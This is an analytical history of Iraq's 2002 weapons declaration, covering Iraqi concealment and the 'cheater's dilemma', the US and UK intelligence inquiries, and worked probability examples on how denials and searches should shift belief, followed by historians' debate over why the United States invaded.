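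Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, described in an Oxford seminar the private papers she had collected from Iraqi scientists and officials who dealt with the inspectors, and from their UN counterparts. She had also read captured records while scholars still could. The private papers are more reliable than memories because they date from the time, but their owners could choose what to keep and what to show her.

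Saddam told his American questioners that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether Iraq had also been wrong not to disclose everything, he called it a very good question but, according to Braut-Hegghammer, never answered it.

### Who wrote the declaration

In early 2002, months before the Security Council demanded a new declaration, Iraqi officials considered printing the old ones in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. Braut-Hegghammer found objections to the plan in letters between scientists, intelligence agencies and other officials. They wrote that publication might break Iraq's treaty obligations not to spread weapons knowledge, and would expose its former foreign suppliers and reveal military details of its missiles. Nobody objected that it would give away a current weapons programme. That omission is stronger evidence than a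 prisoner's denial, because officials privately discussing what publication might reveal had good reason to mention such a programme, although people do not always write down their most secret reasons.

Resolution 1441 then gave Iraq a month to submit the declaration. The National Monitoring Directorate, the agency under Hussam Amin that dealt with the inspectors, issued it. A Higher Committee under the vice-president, Taha Yasin Ramadan, oversaw the directorate. The government had revived the committee that year to prepare for UNMOVIC.

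The drafters were trying to prove that something did not exist, and they feared writing anything that a hostile reader could call a violation. Much of the work they had to describe could have civilian or military uses. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they therefore removed some historical information that Iraq had declared before. The table of imported growth media that Blix found missing in December 2002 may have been one of these cuts, since growth medium feeds harmless bacteria as well as anthrax, but this is a guess. Either way, the caution backfired, because the Council had asked for a complete declaration and the cuts gave Iraq's accusers new omissions to cite.

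Iraqi officials also did not at first answer the claims about uranium and aluminium tubes, which they thought too outlandish to deserve a reply. They began their own investigations only in early 2003, when the IAEA raised the claims with them. This probably explains much of the declaration's silence on the British dossier, which the JIC held against Iraq.

The directorate was badly placed to write a complete account, because part of its job was to hide information. In 1998, after an UNSCOM inspector found the Air Force document on chemical bombs, Saddam ordered a committee under the directorate to clear the weapons factories of records of past programmes. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the directorate destroyed spare copies of papers Iraq had already declared and concealed others that would cause trouble with the UN. An intelligence officer kept some financial papers in a lockbox because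 they were too awkward to declare but valuable enough to keep. The reported order of late 2002 to collect 16 boxes of papers on mismatched munitions figures fits this pattern.

The directorate also enforced the UN's rules inside Iraq, and it had destroyed missile equipment that the Military Industrialization Commission, Huwaysh's organisation, had rebuilt in breach of them. The commission responded by hiding its purchases of equipment with possible weapons uses from the directorate. The directorate therefore did not know everything it was required to tell the UN, and it withheld part of what it did know.

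### Orders that people did not believe

In December 2002 Saddam told senior officials to cooperate completely. The Republican Guard was to hold an "open house" for inspectors by day or night and show them its records, even its battle plans, if they asked. Amin repeated the message to military leaders on 20 January 2003. Five days later he told Guard commanders to sign statements that their units had no banned weapons.

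Some officials disobeyed the new orders to cooperate. Braut-Hegghammer found that Amin spent hours pleading with his own staff to comply, and that individuals went on hiding valuable papers, some hoping to sell them and others waiting for the regime to fall. In 1998 a court had sent a brigadier to prison for failing to hide the Air Force document while inspectors waited at the door. An official who remembered that might well have wondered whether the order to "cooperate completely" was a test.

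Iraq's leaders were also unsure of their own subordinates. On 20 January, six weeks after Iraq had declared that it had no banned weapons, the Military Industrialization Commission ordered its company directors to hand over any that they had. The order makes sense if the government believed its declaration but could not be sure what was in every warehouse, though a suspicious reader could take it as close to a confession. In 2001, Saddam had asked Huwaysh whether he was running any programmes that Saddam did not know about. Huwaysh thought the question was a trap and said no. Braut-Hegghammer has found several such questions in the records. She thinks Saddam asked them because he was worried that he could not keep watch over his scientists, though she concedes that others could read them as interest in such programmes.

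Doubt also reached Saddam's ministers. When President Bush threatened Iraq in September 2002, Saddam asked them what anyone could discover "when we have nothing". Huwaysh, who ran the factories, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he couldn't see why Bush would be so sure without proof.

### A receipt for destruction is a confession

Iraq could have avoided most of its later trouble by destroying the weapons in front of inspectors in 1991, as it did with 48 of its missiles. A 2004 CIA study, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, suggests why it did not. Iraq had already given the UN a declaration that left weapons out, and by destroying the undeclared items in secret, it could make its false statements "correct in a legalistic sense".

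This plan also required Iraq to destroy paperwork. A record of soldiers blowing up 100 bombs would show that Iraq had possessed those bombs, which it wanted to hide. So Iraq destroyed or dismantled most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have confirmed the destruction. According to Braut-Hegghammer, several Iraqi officials later said independently that they had feared that admitting to weapons nobody knew about would bring an attack.

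The plan might have worked if the inspectors had never found out about the weapons. Once they did, Iraq needed the proof of their destruction that it had discarded. After Kamel's defection, Tariq Aziz told Saddam that the UN now knew of 200 biological bombs, and "we must prove that they have been destroyed".

Iraq had trouble providing each kind of evidence that Blix would accept. Some surviving documents would have exposed other secrets. Iraq hid its records of destroying Scud missile fuel, for example, because they would have shown that it had made one of the ingredients itself. Many witnesses belonged to the security services, which had carried out much of the destruction, and the leadership refused to name those services in its declarations. Inspectors could establish little from the physical remains of the anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had poured into the ground.

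So Iraq could make a true statement in 2002 without being able to prove it. The proof would have had to come from 1991, and better behaviour afterwards could not create it. Amir al-Saadi still proposed several ways to settle the open questions in February and March 2003. Braut-Hegghammer says that Blix thought they could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. She adds that they would have settled the questions in substance but never completely, and UNMOVIC's working paper of March 2003 expressed even more doubt.

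### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls Iraq's resulting position the "cheater's dilemma." The leadership had to decide how much to reveal when new admissions made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Officials who did not reliably carry out orders made the problem worse.

The clearest example is the argument behind Iraq's 1995 admission of its biological programme. Aziz wanted to admit to the programme, and told Saddam at a recorded meeting in May that France and Russia could not defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Kamel argued against admitting that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among the chemical ones in its declarations, so he argued that a confession would make the inspectors reopen every file and prolong sanctions indefinitely. The partial admission in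 July was a compromise between the two men, and hardly anyone could have believed it.

Kamel's prediction was largely right. His defection forced Iraq to admit the rest and hand over the documents at his farm, but the admissions gained it no trust. The CIA's study concluded that they "strengthened the West's perception of Iraq as a successful and efficient deceiver". It also judged that the handover, though staged, was a real attempt to disclose the truth while saving face.

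The dilemma explains much of Iraq's conduct in 2002. The account Iraq gave of its anthrax that December was false, and correcting it would have meant admitting to eleven more years of lying while an American army was on its way. *Cheaters Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2023), a seminar summary, describes a problem in which "new admissions of past deception would bolster the case for war". Resolution 1441 made this worse by counting false statements as part of a further material breach, so an honest correction in January would have been evidence against the December declaration.

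But if Iraq's leaders admitted only what others already knew, it is unclear why they volunteered the flights in which the Al Samoud missile exceeded its range limit. Saddam's attitude to missiles may explain this. Several officials said he did not regard ballistic missiles as weapons of mass destruction and had never accepted the 150-kilometre rule. According to Huwaysh, he thought he could bargain with the Council over range once the inspectors were satisfied about the other weapons.

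The dilemma does not excuse hiding documents either. The CIA's study dates the end of major concealment to 1995. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq continued to hide documents until 2003. Both can be right if "major" refers to weapons and equipment, but Blix was asking for documents.

### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

Many accounts hold that Saddam deliberately kept his enemies unsure about his weapons. UN inspectors suggested to Washington and London as early as 1992 that Iraq might not want its neighbours, above all Iran, to see it disarmed. According to the National Security Archive (2013), Saddam told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran unsure and deter it. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva says the ambiguity was also aimed at Iraq's Shia majority, who Saddam feared might rebel.

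Saddam certainly bluffed his own generals. Until late 2002 he let them believe he had "something in his hand", Huwaysh said. When he told them Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, morale fell quickly. Aziz said the news surprised them.

The theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran explains the declaration poorly. Iraq publicly denied having the weapons, at great length, and Saddam told his army the same thing around the same time. Defenders of the theory can reply that blocking inspectors suggested to Iran that Iraq had weapons, whatever the documents said. This fits the 1990s better than December 2002, when Saddam ordered his troops to open their bases and files to inspectors. Full compliance with that order would have ended the bluff.

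The private records also offer little support for the Iran theory. In the recorded arguments over what to admit in 1995, Saddam's advisers discuss the Americans, the French and the Russians. In correspondence from early 2002, the only secrets officials wanted to protect for defence reasons were the military details of missiles. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds "no new evidence" for the theory and treats it as a needless complication.

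The remaining evidence is Saddam's own word, and his accounts conflict. In one, he fooled Iran, but he also insisted to his American questioners that Iraq had told the UN the truth in the 1990s and that nobody had believed it. Having lost his country, he had an obvious reason to prefer the first account. Still, he kept his thoughts from his ministers, so the tapes may not contain all his motives. He may have been content for Iran to stay uncertain without having shaped his declarations for that purpose.

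### Saddam's safety and his regime's crimes

A former senior official told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam was convinced inspectors could pinpoint his location for American aircraft to bomb. For this reason, he ordered his men in late 1998 to keep inspectors out of a Ba'th Party headquarters. In 2002 and 2003, security officers accompanied the inspection teams and radioed ahead so that he could avoid them. He once left a palace by the back gate as inspectors arrived. Guards also hid personnel lists, papers about his family and records of prisoners.

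All this explains the locked doors and hurried vehicle movements, which looked to outsiders like the hiding of weapons. It explains less about the text of the declaration, which did not have to disclose Saddam's whereabouts. The security services connect the two, because Iraq could not give a convincing account of how it destroyed its weapons without describing what those services did, and it would not do that.

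The services had past crimes to hide as well as their methods. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about avoiding the fate of the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg. A full history of the biological programme would have been evidence in such a trial.

Amin gave a similar reason for the secrecy about chemical weapons. Iraq's leaders feared that Iran would sue for compensation for the people Iraq had killed and injured with these weapons in the 1980s, so they forbade any paper or discussion that described the attacks. If the Iraq Survey Group was right that Iraq dropped its three VX bombs on Iran, this fear would explain why Iraq described them as a storage test.

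The evidence for this motive is mixed. When interrogators asked Aziz about the Air Force document, he said the committee considered its delivery times and methods sensitive, then called it a matter of national security. He did not mention lawsuits, at least in the remarks the Iraq Survey Group published. Iraq gave the document to UNMOVIC in late 2002, so whatever the fear was, the threat of invasion outweighed it.

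### Sanctions with inspectors or without

A threat of punishment works only if the target believes the punishment will stop when it complies. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes Iraq's lack of this belief as the main obstacle to its openness in the 1990s. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained on tape that he had given up all his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

American policy gave him reason to think so. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam's government official policy. Saddam liked to tell his ministers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Al-Saadi said that he and his colleagues "lost faith with UNSCOM" after the dispute over VX in the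 summer of 1998.

In a meeting about a week before he shut the inspectors out in 1998, Saddam said Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in three years and the last 5 per cent might take another ten. He was afraid his own comrades might think he still had weapons, and he told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." This was an exaggeration, given the papers his officials were hiding. But he was talking in private to men he had no evident reason to deceive on this point, so the remark is some of the strongest evidence that he believed his own denial.

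Despair explains why Iraq ended inspections in 1998 better than it explains the declaration. *Sanctions with Inspectors* acknowledges that its theory does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in after Resolution 1441. According to a former senior officer, Saddam hoped in December 2002 that the inspectors would find nothing and that the Council would then lift the sanctions. If so, he would have wanted the declaration to succeed.

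By January he thought war inevitable, and others came to share his fatalism. At a dinner in Baghdad in February, Amin told Blix that nothing either side did would make a difference: "Whatever we do, it is a done deal." Al-Saadi said at one of his last press conferences that Iraq was trying only to avoid supplying the case for war, not to escape it.

### Where historians still disagree

Scholars using much the same records differ over whom to blame. Braut-Hegghammer gives great weight to Iraq's own disorder. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the dilemma she describes but objects that she blames too much of the tragedy on Iraqi mismanagement, when the United States never made a credible promise to stop. The two accounts are compatible for the 1990s but diverge more over 2002, since disorder inside Iraq could have spoiled a declaration even if Washington had been willing to accept a good one.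 The chapter cites Bush's remark about Saddam to senators in March 2002, that he was "taking him out", as a sign that Washington was not willing.

Saddam's intentions are also disputed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that his government never intended to meet the spirit of the UN's demands. Two of his aides said that on the second day of the bombing in December 1998, he signed a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every Security Council decision since the Gulf War. But only three copies existed, neither aide knew of any action taken on it, and Amin's directorate went on enforcing the UN's rules. Braut-Hegghammer found that when scientists proposed new weapons programmes in these years, their superiors rejected the proposals because the programmes would violate UN resolutions.

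The Duck of Minerva writer and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about whether Iraq tried to convince anyone. The Duck of Minerva writer thinks Saddam deliberately confused matters until the end. Braut-Hegghammer finds it hard to see what else Iraq could have done, apart from being less cautious about ambiguous information. Her view is fair to al-Saadi, who made real proposals, but too generous to the government as a whole if someone did order the removal of the 16 boxes. The captured tapes and papers might show who gave any such order and why, but the American archive where scholars could read them has closed.

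## How the inference went wrong

Iraq's leaders did much to make their true denial look false, but their conduct does not fully explain how certain their accusers became. By October 2002 American analysts had gone from suspecting that Iraq still had weapons to stating that it did, although they had collected very little reliable information since the inspectors left. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain later tried to explain the change.

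### What the inquiries could examine

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) reported in July 2004 on how American agencies had assessed Iraq's weapons, but not on how politicians had used the assessments. The committee postponed that subject until after the November presidential election, and Republican members then delayed it further, according to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a book chapter on American intelligence about Iraq's nuclear programme. The second report, which compared officials' public statements with the intelligence, came out only in June 2008 and got much less attention.

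The Silberman-Robb Commission worked under a similar limit. It could read every document the agencies had used, including articles from the President's daily briefing, but it explained in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. So neither the 2004 nor the 2005 American report can clear policymakers of misusing it.

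In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, also reported in July 2004. According to *What the Butler said* (Pullinger, 2004), its main task was to look for discrepancies between the intelligence the government had gathered, how it had used that intelligence, and what searchers had since found. Butler left the question of whether Iraq had weapons to the Iraq Survey Group, which had not yet reported. He said in his launch statement, *The Review of Intelligence*, that he had not commented on other countries' agencies.

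The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot had the widest remit. Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, said it covered British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including whether the invasion had been right and necessary. Unlike Butler, the inquiry knew that in September 2004, two months after his review, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant part of the intelligence behind the JIC's assessments. The inquiry's *Executive Summary* mentions this when explaining that it did not comment in detail on the conclusions of earlier British investigations.

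### A hypothesis that hardened

The inquiries largely agreed on how the mistake began. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden its programmes and could not account for old stocks, so analysts supposed that it probably still had some. The Silberman-Robb Commission considered this hypothesis reasonable but blamed the analysts for letting it become a presumption, after which they "began to fit the facts to the theory". The analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war and were determined not to do so again.

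One result was that the analysts reversed the burden of proof. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The commission thought this confused policy with analysis. The US government could demand that Iraq prove it had disarmed, but the analysts were supposed to estimate whether it had.

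Butler found a similar habit in London. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report that quotes his review, he was impressed by the JIC's nuclear assessments of the later 1990s, which considered alternative explanations and openly corrected earlier mistakes. He found the chemical and biological assessments less complete. Their writers had used a different "burden of proof" in testing Iraq's declarations, and he saw signs that they had leaned towards the worst case without always saying so. He acknowledged that their job was harder, because a state can hide chemical and biological work among civilian materials.

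The Senate committee blamed "group think", the tendency of people who work together to stop questioning shared beliefs, and PBS (2004) reported that Butler's findings echoed this. IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report condemns Tony Blair's rush to war* quotes Chilcot as describing an "ingrained belief" and saying that nobody had challenged the flawed assessments. His inquiry found that neither the JIC nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. Iraq had destroyed them unilaterally, but on 18 March 2003 Blair told Parliament that the idea that Saddam had decided to do so was "palpably absurd".

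The belief that Iraq had banned weapons also affected which information reached the analysts. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers took this for disinformation and did not always pursue these sources. Between June 2000 and January 2003, the agencies used technical sensors to produce more than 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons. None gave a definite sign of weapons activity, and the reports hardly influenced the assessments.

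### Judgments built on judgments

Analysts turned thin evidence into a confident estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. They based it largely on what inspectors could not account for and on how much Iraq's factories could make. They also judged that Iraq had added "much" of the stock in the past year. Satellite pictures from the spring of 2002 showed lorries moving goods at ammunition depots, and analysts took the loads for chemical munitions. After the war, the agency that interprets such pictures concluded that the activity had probably been ordinary maintenance and supply.

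The analysts may well also have mistaken an increase in satellite photographs for an increase in activity. The United States more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and began covering depots that it had not photographed regularly before, but nobody made this clear to the analysts.

The commission called this "layering", meaning that analysts built one judgment on another without carrying the doubts forward. They also did this from one type of weapon to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst said he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons led them back to their earlier view, because they reasoned that an Iraq hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

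A conclusion that depends on several uncertain judgments is less certain than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 per cent sure that Iraq kept some chemical weapons. He is also 80 per cent sure that, if it did, the lorries were carrying them, and 80 per cent sure that, if they were, Iraq had been making more. He should then be only 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but if he treats each step as settled before taking the next, he will report 80 per cent.

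Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading the report once should raise her confidence in the claim to 75 per cent. If she reads the same informant's story in three briefings and counts it as three separate reports, her confidence will reach 96 per cent. The commission found that a steady run of articles in the President's daily briefing gave this kind of false confirmation.

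Butler rejected the view that single-source intelligence is always suspect, according to extracts from his report printed in The Independent. The Silberman-Robb Commission was willing to let analysts use informants who were not fully vetted, but it wanted readers of intelligence reports to know how much the agencies trusted each source, which policymakers had not known about Curveball.

Some of the remaining caveats disappeared because the agencies were rushed. A National Intelligence Estimate normally takes several months, but they wrote the one on Iraq in about three weeks after a senator asked for it on 9 September 2002, with one long meeting to settle their differences. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, was already preparing a public paper on the same subject for the White House. When its staff tried to make the two texts agree, phrases such as "we assess"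 dropped out of the key judgments. An admission that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War remained, but only on page 13.

Analysts also told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding whether soldiers should carry gas masks. But the analysts did not disclose this leaning in the estimate, which members of Congress were about to use to decide whether to go to war.

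### Wrong but reasonable?

The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed the official reports in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He thought the belief in Iraqi weapons was reasonable, although it was wrong and the agencies were too confident in it. In a 2010 book, he wrote that, on the evidence most Western governments had, a "responsible judgment could not have been" that the programmes had ceased (quoted by Debs and Monteiro). On this view, better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

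The Silberman-Robb Commission thought that an estimate based openly on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong but "far more defensible". In its view, the agencies' worst fault was presenting inferences from that conduct as if secret information had confirmed them. It doubted that even a good source among Saddam's confidants would have removed all suspicion.

Jervis's argument is convincing for October 2002, when inspectors had been away for almost four years, but weaker for March 2003. A responsible judgment about nuclear weapons could have changed considerably after the IAEA's findings that winter, but the commission found that the agencies did not correct their main errors in those months. His argument still had force for chemical and biological weapons when the war began, because they are much easier to hide.

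### Did policy shape the intelligence?

The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgment, and every analyst it asked denied that it had. The CIA's ombudsman, who investigates complaints of political interference, had reached the same conclusion, although he thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure to produce than any in the agency's history. The analysts' denials deserve some weight, but they were in effect being asked about their own integrity, and they may not have known if they had slowly absorbed what their bosses wanted to hear.

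The commission reported that analysts described a climate in which managers at the CIA's weapons centre rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. It also cited an April 2004 survey in which 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for the CIA's whole analytical branch was 23 per cent, so the problem was not limited to work on Iraq.

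*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* dates the political influence much earlier. It argues that after the Cold War, American planners needed new enemies to justify a large army, and Iraq became the model of the "rogue state". Successive administrations then committed themselves to removing Saddam. This left only one acceptable view in Washington, that he still had the weapons or the means to make them, and the agencies failed to notice that the IAEA had dismantled his nuclear programme. The chapter presents this as a hypothesis because most of the records are still secret. It also quotes the leaked British Downing Street memo, which described intelligence and facts as "fixed around the policy".

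The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the agencies had made most of their fundamental errors well before the autumn of 2002. This counts against the idea that the Bush administration's war plans produced the belief that Iraq was armed, but not against the idea that American policy had influenced the agencies since the early 1990s. A better objection to that second idea is that other countries' intelligence services also thought Iraq was armed, including some whose governments opposed the war. These services knew of Iraq's deceptions, as the Americans did, but did not share the Americans' policy.

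There is much less doubt that politicians overstated what the agencies told them. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, complained that administration officials had dropped the agencies' caveats and probabilities and had treated it as certain that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists, which the CIA had not believed. The Senate committee's 2008 report found that most public claims about Iraq's weapons matched the agencies' estimates but often left out their doubts and disagreements. It also found that the claim about arming terrorists contradicted the intelligence.

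The Iraq Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about Britain. Blair's foreword to the September 2002 dossier called Iraq a "current and serious threat" to British interests. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War*, the inquiry accepted that he believed this but found that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) did not. The JIC thought Iraq mattered mainly to its own region. Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government* includes the finding that the JIC was also partly at fault, because it never made clear to Blair that the intelligence had not proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical or biological weapons.

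### What a denial and a search are worth

A worked example with invented numbers can show how much the declaration itself should have counted. An official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden stocks, and Iraq then denies it. She assumes that an armed Iraq would deny it nine times out of ten and that a disarmed Iraq always would.

Imagine 100 countries in Iraq's position. Ninety have stocks, and 81 of those deny it. Ten have none, and all ten deny it. Of the 91 denials, 81 are false, so after hearing one the official should still be 89 per cent sure that Iraq is armed. In general:

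*New belief = (old belief × chance of the evidence if armed) ÷ (old belief × chance if armed + (1 − old belief) × chance if disarmed)*

The same rule works for a search that finds nothing. Each row below starts from 90 per cent.

| What the official learns | Chance if Iraq has stocks | Chance if it has none | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq denies having stocks | 0.9 | 1 | 89% |
| A search that misses real stocks half the time finds nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 82% |
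| A search that misses them one time in twenty finds nothing | 0.05 | 1 | 31% |
| A search that she thinks can never succeed finds nothing | 1 | 1 | 90% |

The denial barely changes her belief that Iraq has weapons, and it should not strengthen that belief. A longer or better-written denial would change little unless it also told inspectors where to dig and whom to interview. The thorough search moves her from near-certainty that Iraq has weapons to thinking that it is probably disarmed. The quality of the inspections, rather than the wording of the declaration, could therefore settle the matter.

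The last row describes analysts who attributed every failed search to Iraqi concealment. Their reasoning was consistent, but they needed evidence of Iraq's skill at concealment that was independent of the failed searches.

Several weak searches can add up to a strong one, but only if each has an independent chance of finding the anthrax. Five such searches that each miss half the time would lower her belief to 22 per cent. Five visits to the wrong warehouses would barely lower it if the anthrax were in a tanker no one had thought of.

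Nobody knows how likely inspectors were to miss something Iraq had hidden, but they were much less likely to miss a large enrichment programme than old anthrax. An official who judged the two separately would have doubted the nuclear claim by the end of March 2003 but still worried about the biological one.

### The price of each mistake

Even a well-founded belief of 31 per cent does not tell a government what to do. That depends on how much worse it would be to clear an armed Iraq than to accuse a disarmed one. Let *p* be the chance that Iraq is armed, *A* the cost of a false accusation and *C* the cost of a false clearance. Accusing risks a loss of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and clearing risks *p* × *C*. Accusing is therefore the better choice when

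*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *C*)

If a false accusation and a false clearance are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and an official whose estimate is 31 per cent should not accuse. If she thinks a false clearance is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and she should. Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to accuse. The "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, which treats a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty, amounts to thinking a false clearance is 99 times worse.

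A burden of proof sets how probable a claim must be before people act on it. Powell set a very low threshold when he presumed that Iraq was armed until it proved otherwise. Such caution can be defensible when the feared event is a nuclear attack, but it does harm if applied twice. If analysts raise an estimate from 40 to 90 per cent out of caution, and ministers, also out of caution, act on anything over 30 per cent, the ministers will believe that the probability is far above their threshold when it is only just above it.

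Debs and Monteiro based a theory of the Iraq war on a choice like this, and summarised it on the Duck of Minerva blog. In their model, a rising state decides whether to build nuclear weapons, which would take time and money. A stronger state decides whether to attack first, but can't see what the rising state has decided. They assume the stronger state would attack if it knew the rising state was building weapons.

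If the stronger state could see everything the weaker one did, there would be no war, because the weaker state would know that any attempt to build weapons would bring an attack. When the stronger state can't see everything, neither side can safely follow a fixed policy. Similarly, if train passengers always pay, the railway stops checking tickets, and if it never checks, they stop paying. So the weaker state sometimes builds weapons and the stronger one sometimes strikes, and some of the strikes hit a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken". The leaders who start them have not acted irrationally, given what they could know.

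In a simplified example with invented figures, a war would cause the stronger state losses of 20, and a nuclear-armed rival would cause it losses of 100. The state gains by striking whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is building a weapon exceeds 20 per cent. That threshold drops if the state fears the weapon more or expects smaller losses from war. Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered Washington's threshold by making it more afraid of an Iraqi bomb in terrorists' hands and less confident that its agencies would give warning. The victory of 1991 suggested that losses in a war would be small. North Korea, by contrast, could have done enormous damage with its conventional weapons, so the United States did not attack it.

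David Lake, a political scientist, replied that much of the war was due to bias and self-delusion. He argued that Washington had not sought the best information about what the war would cost and had not heeded evidence that Iraq had stopped its programmes. The Bush administration may therefore have had the wrong numbers on both sides of the formula. Readers of the blog objected that demanding incontrovertible proof of disarmament meant asking Iraq to prove a negative. One asked how it could be rational to treat the same small risk differently after an unrelated attack. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that their approach cannot explain where a government's fears come from.

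William Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, argued that inspections not only supply information but also close off the cheapest places to build a weapon, which makes cheating more expensive and a promise not to cheat more believable. He also pointed to February 2003, when about 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait and Iraqi officials had become, in Blix's words, "almost frantic" to submit material. Spaniel thought that a government worried only about what it didn't know would have used this opening, but that the Bush administration ignored it.

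Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix had written this in a later memoir and that his reports to the Security Council at the time were ambiguous. Those reports were ambiguous about chemical and biological weapons, but Debs and Monteiro's model concerns nuclear weapons, and ElBaradei's report of 7 March was clear about those. They also write that Saddam refused to acknowledge that his nuclear programme was gone, although the declaration stated that Iraq had abandoned it in 1991.

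A better defence of the model is that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programme, it might have doubted that it would detect a new one in time. Searching Iraq's factories that spring could not have resolved that doubt. The Security Council planned to address it by continuing to monitor Iraq after sanctions ended, but the model leaves out this option because it allows only a choice between striking and doing nothing.

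## What the misjudgment cost

The formula for deciding whether to accuse a state requires an estimate of the harm a false accusation would do. For Iraq, that estimate depends on how much the accusation contributed to the war. American and British officials had wrongly believed for years that Iraq had banned weapons, and that belief could have led to war even if the declaration changed few minds.

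### Did the declaration lead to the war?

Douglas Feith, head of policy at the Pentagon from 2001 to 2005, thinks the declaration was the turning point. According to Orton's *Why Was There Ever An American Occupation of Iraq?* (2019), Feith argues in his memoir, *War and Decision*, that the document convinced Bush that Saddam would never disarm voluntarily, so the United States would have to disarm him by force. Feith quotes Bush telling the National Security Council that "war is inevitable", according to Democracy Now!. History News Network's *Doug Feith ... Ex-Defense Official Assails Colleagues Over Run-Up to War* dates the remark to 18 December 2002, the day before Powell announced his verdict. A senior aide to Bush gave the Financial Times a similar account, placing the critical "internal moment" in the second week of December, when officials briefed the president on the declaration.

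These accounts agree on the month, but all come from people with an interest in showing that Iraq's conduct had left Bush no choice. British records suggest that the White House was already moving towards war. According to *Development of the military options for an invasion of Iraq*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, Sir David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, met Condoleezza Rice in Washington on 9 December. He reported that she "made no effort to hide" that the administration would now build a case for early military action, probably in the middle or end of February. She denied that military planning was setting the timetable. Washington had received its copy of the 12,000-page declaration only about a day earlier, so she can't have been reacting to much more than Iraq's denial that it had weapons.

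White House staff had ruled out taking Saddam's word months before the declaration. In a paper for a meeting on 30 August, they wrote that Iraq's record made it "impossible to extend it the presumption of good faith", according to the notes to "United Nations Bound", a chapter of Feith's memoir *War and Decision*. They concluded that only a representative government could be counted on to meet American concerns, though they left open how Iraq would get one. Anyone who held that view would have rejected even a perfect declaration from Saddam.

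### What historians say about the causes

Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists, a danger that looked much worse after 11 September 2001. The hegemony school holds that it invaded mainly to preserve American dominance, by showing strength or spreading democracy, and that the weapons were mostly a pretext.

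The schools also tend to date the decision to go to war differently. Melvyn Leffler, the leading historian of the security school, puts it in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to comply fully with the new inspections. Richard Haass, then a senior State Department official, puts it in July 2002, and John Prados in the early spring of that year. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration was irrevocably committed to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, though still far from a formal decision. If any of the earlier dates is right, rejecting the declaration helped sell the war but did not cause it.

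In *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, Butt (2019) challenges the weapons explanation most directly, arguing that the United States wanted to restore its reputation by defeating a defiant enemy. On this view, nothing Saddam could have offered would have prevented war. Butt objects that scholars who blame fear of weapons rely on public statements officials made to persuade a sceptical audience. He also points out that in early 2002 American agencies did not count Iraq among their five most pressing concerns.

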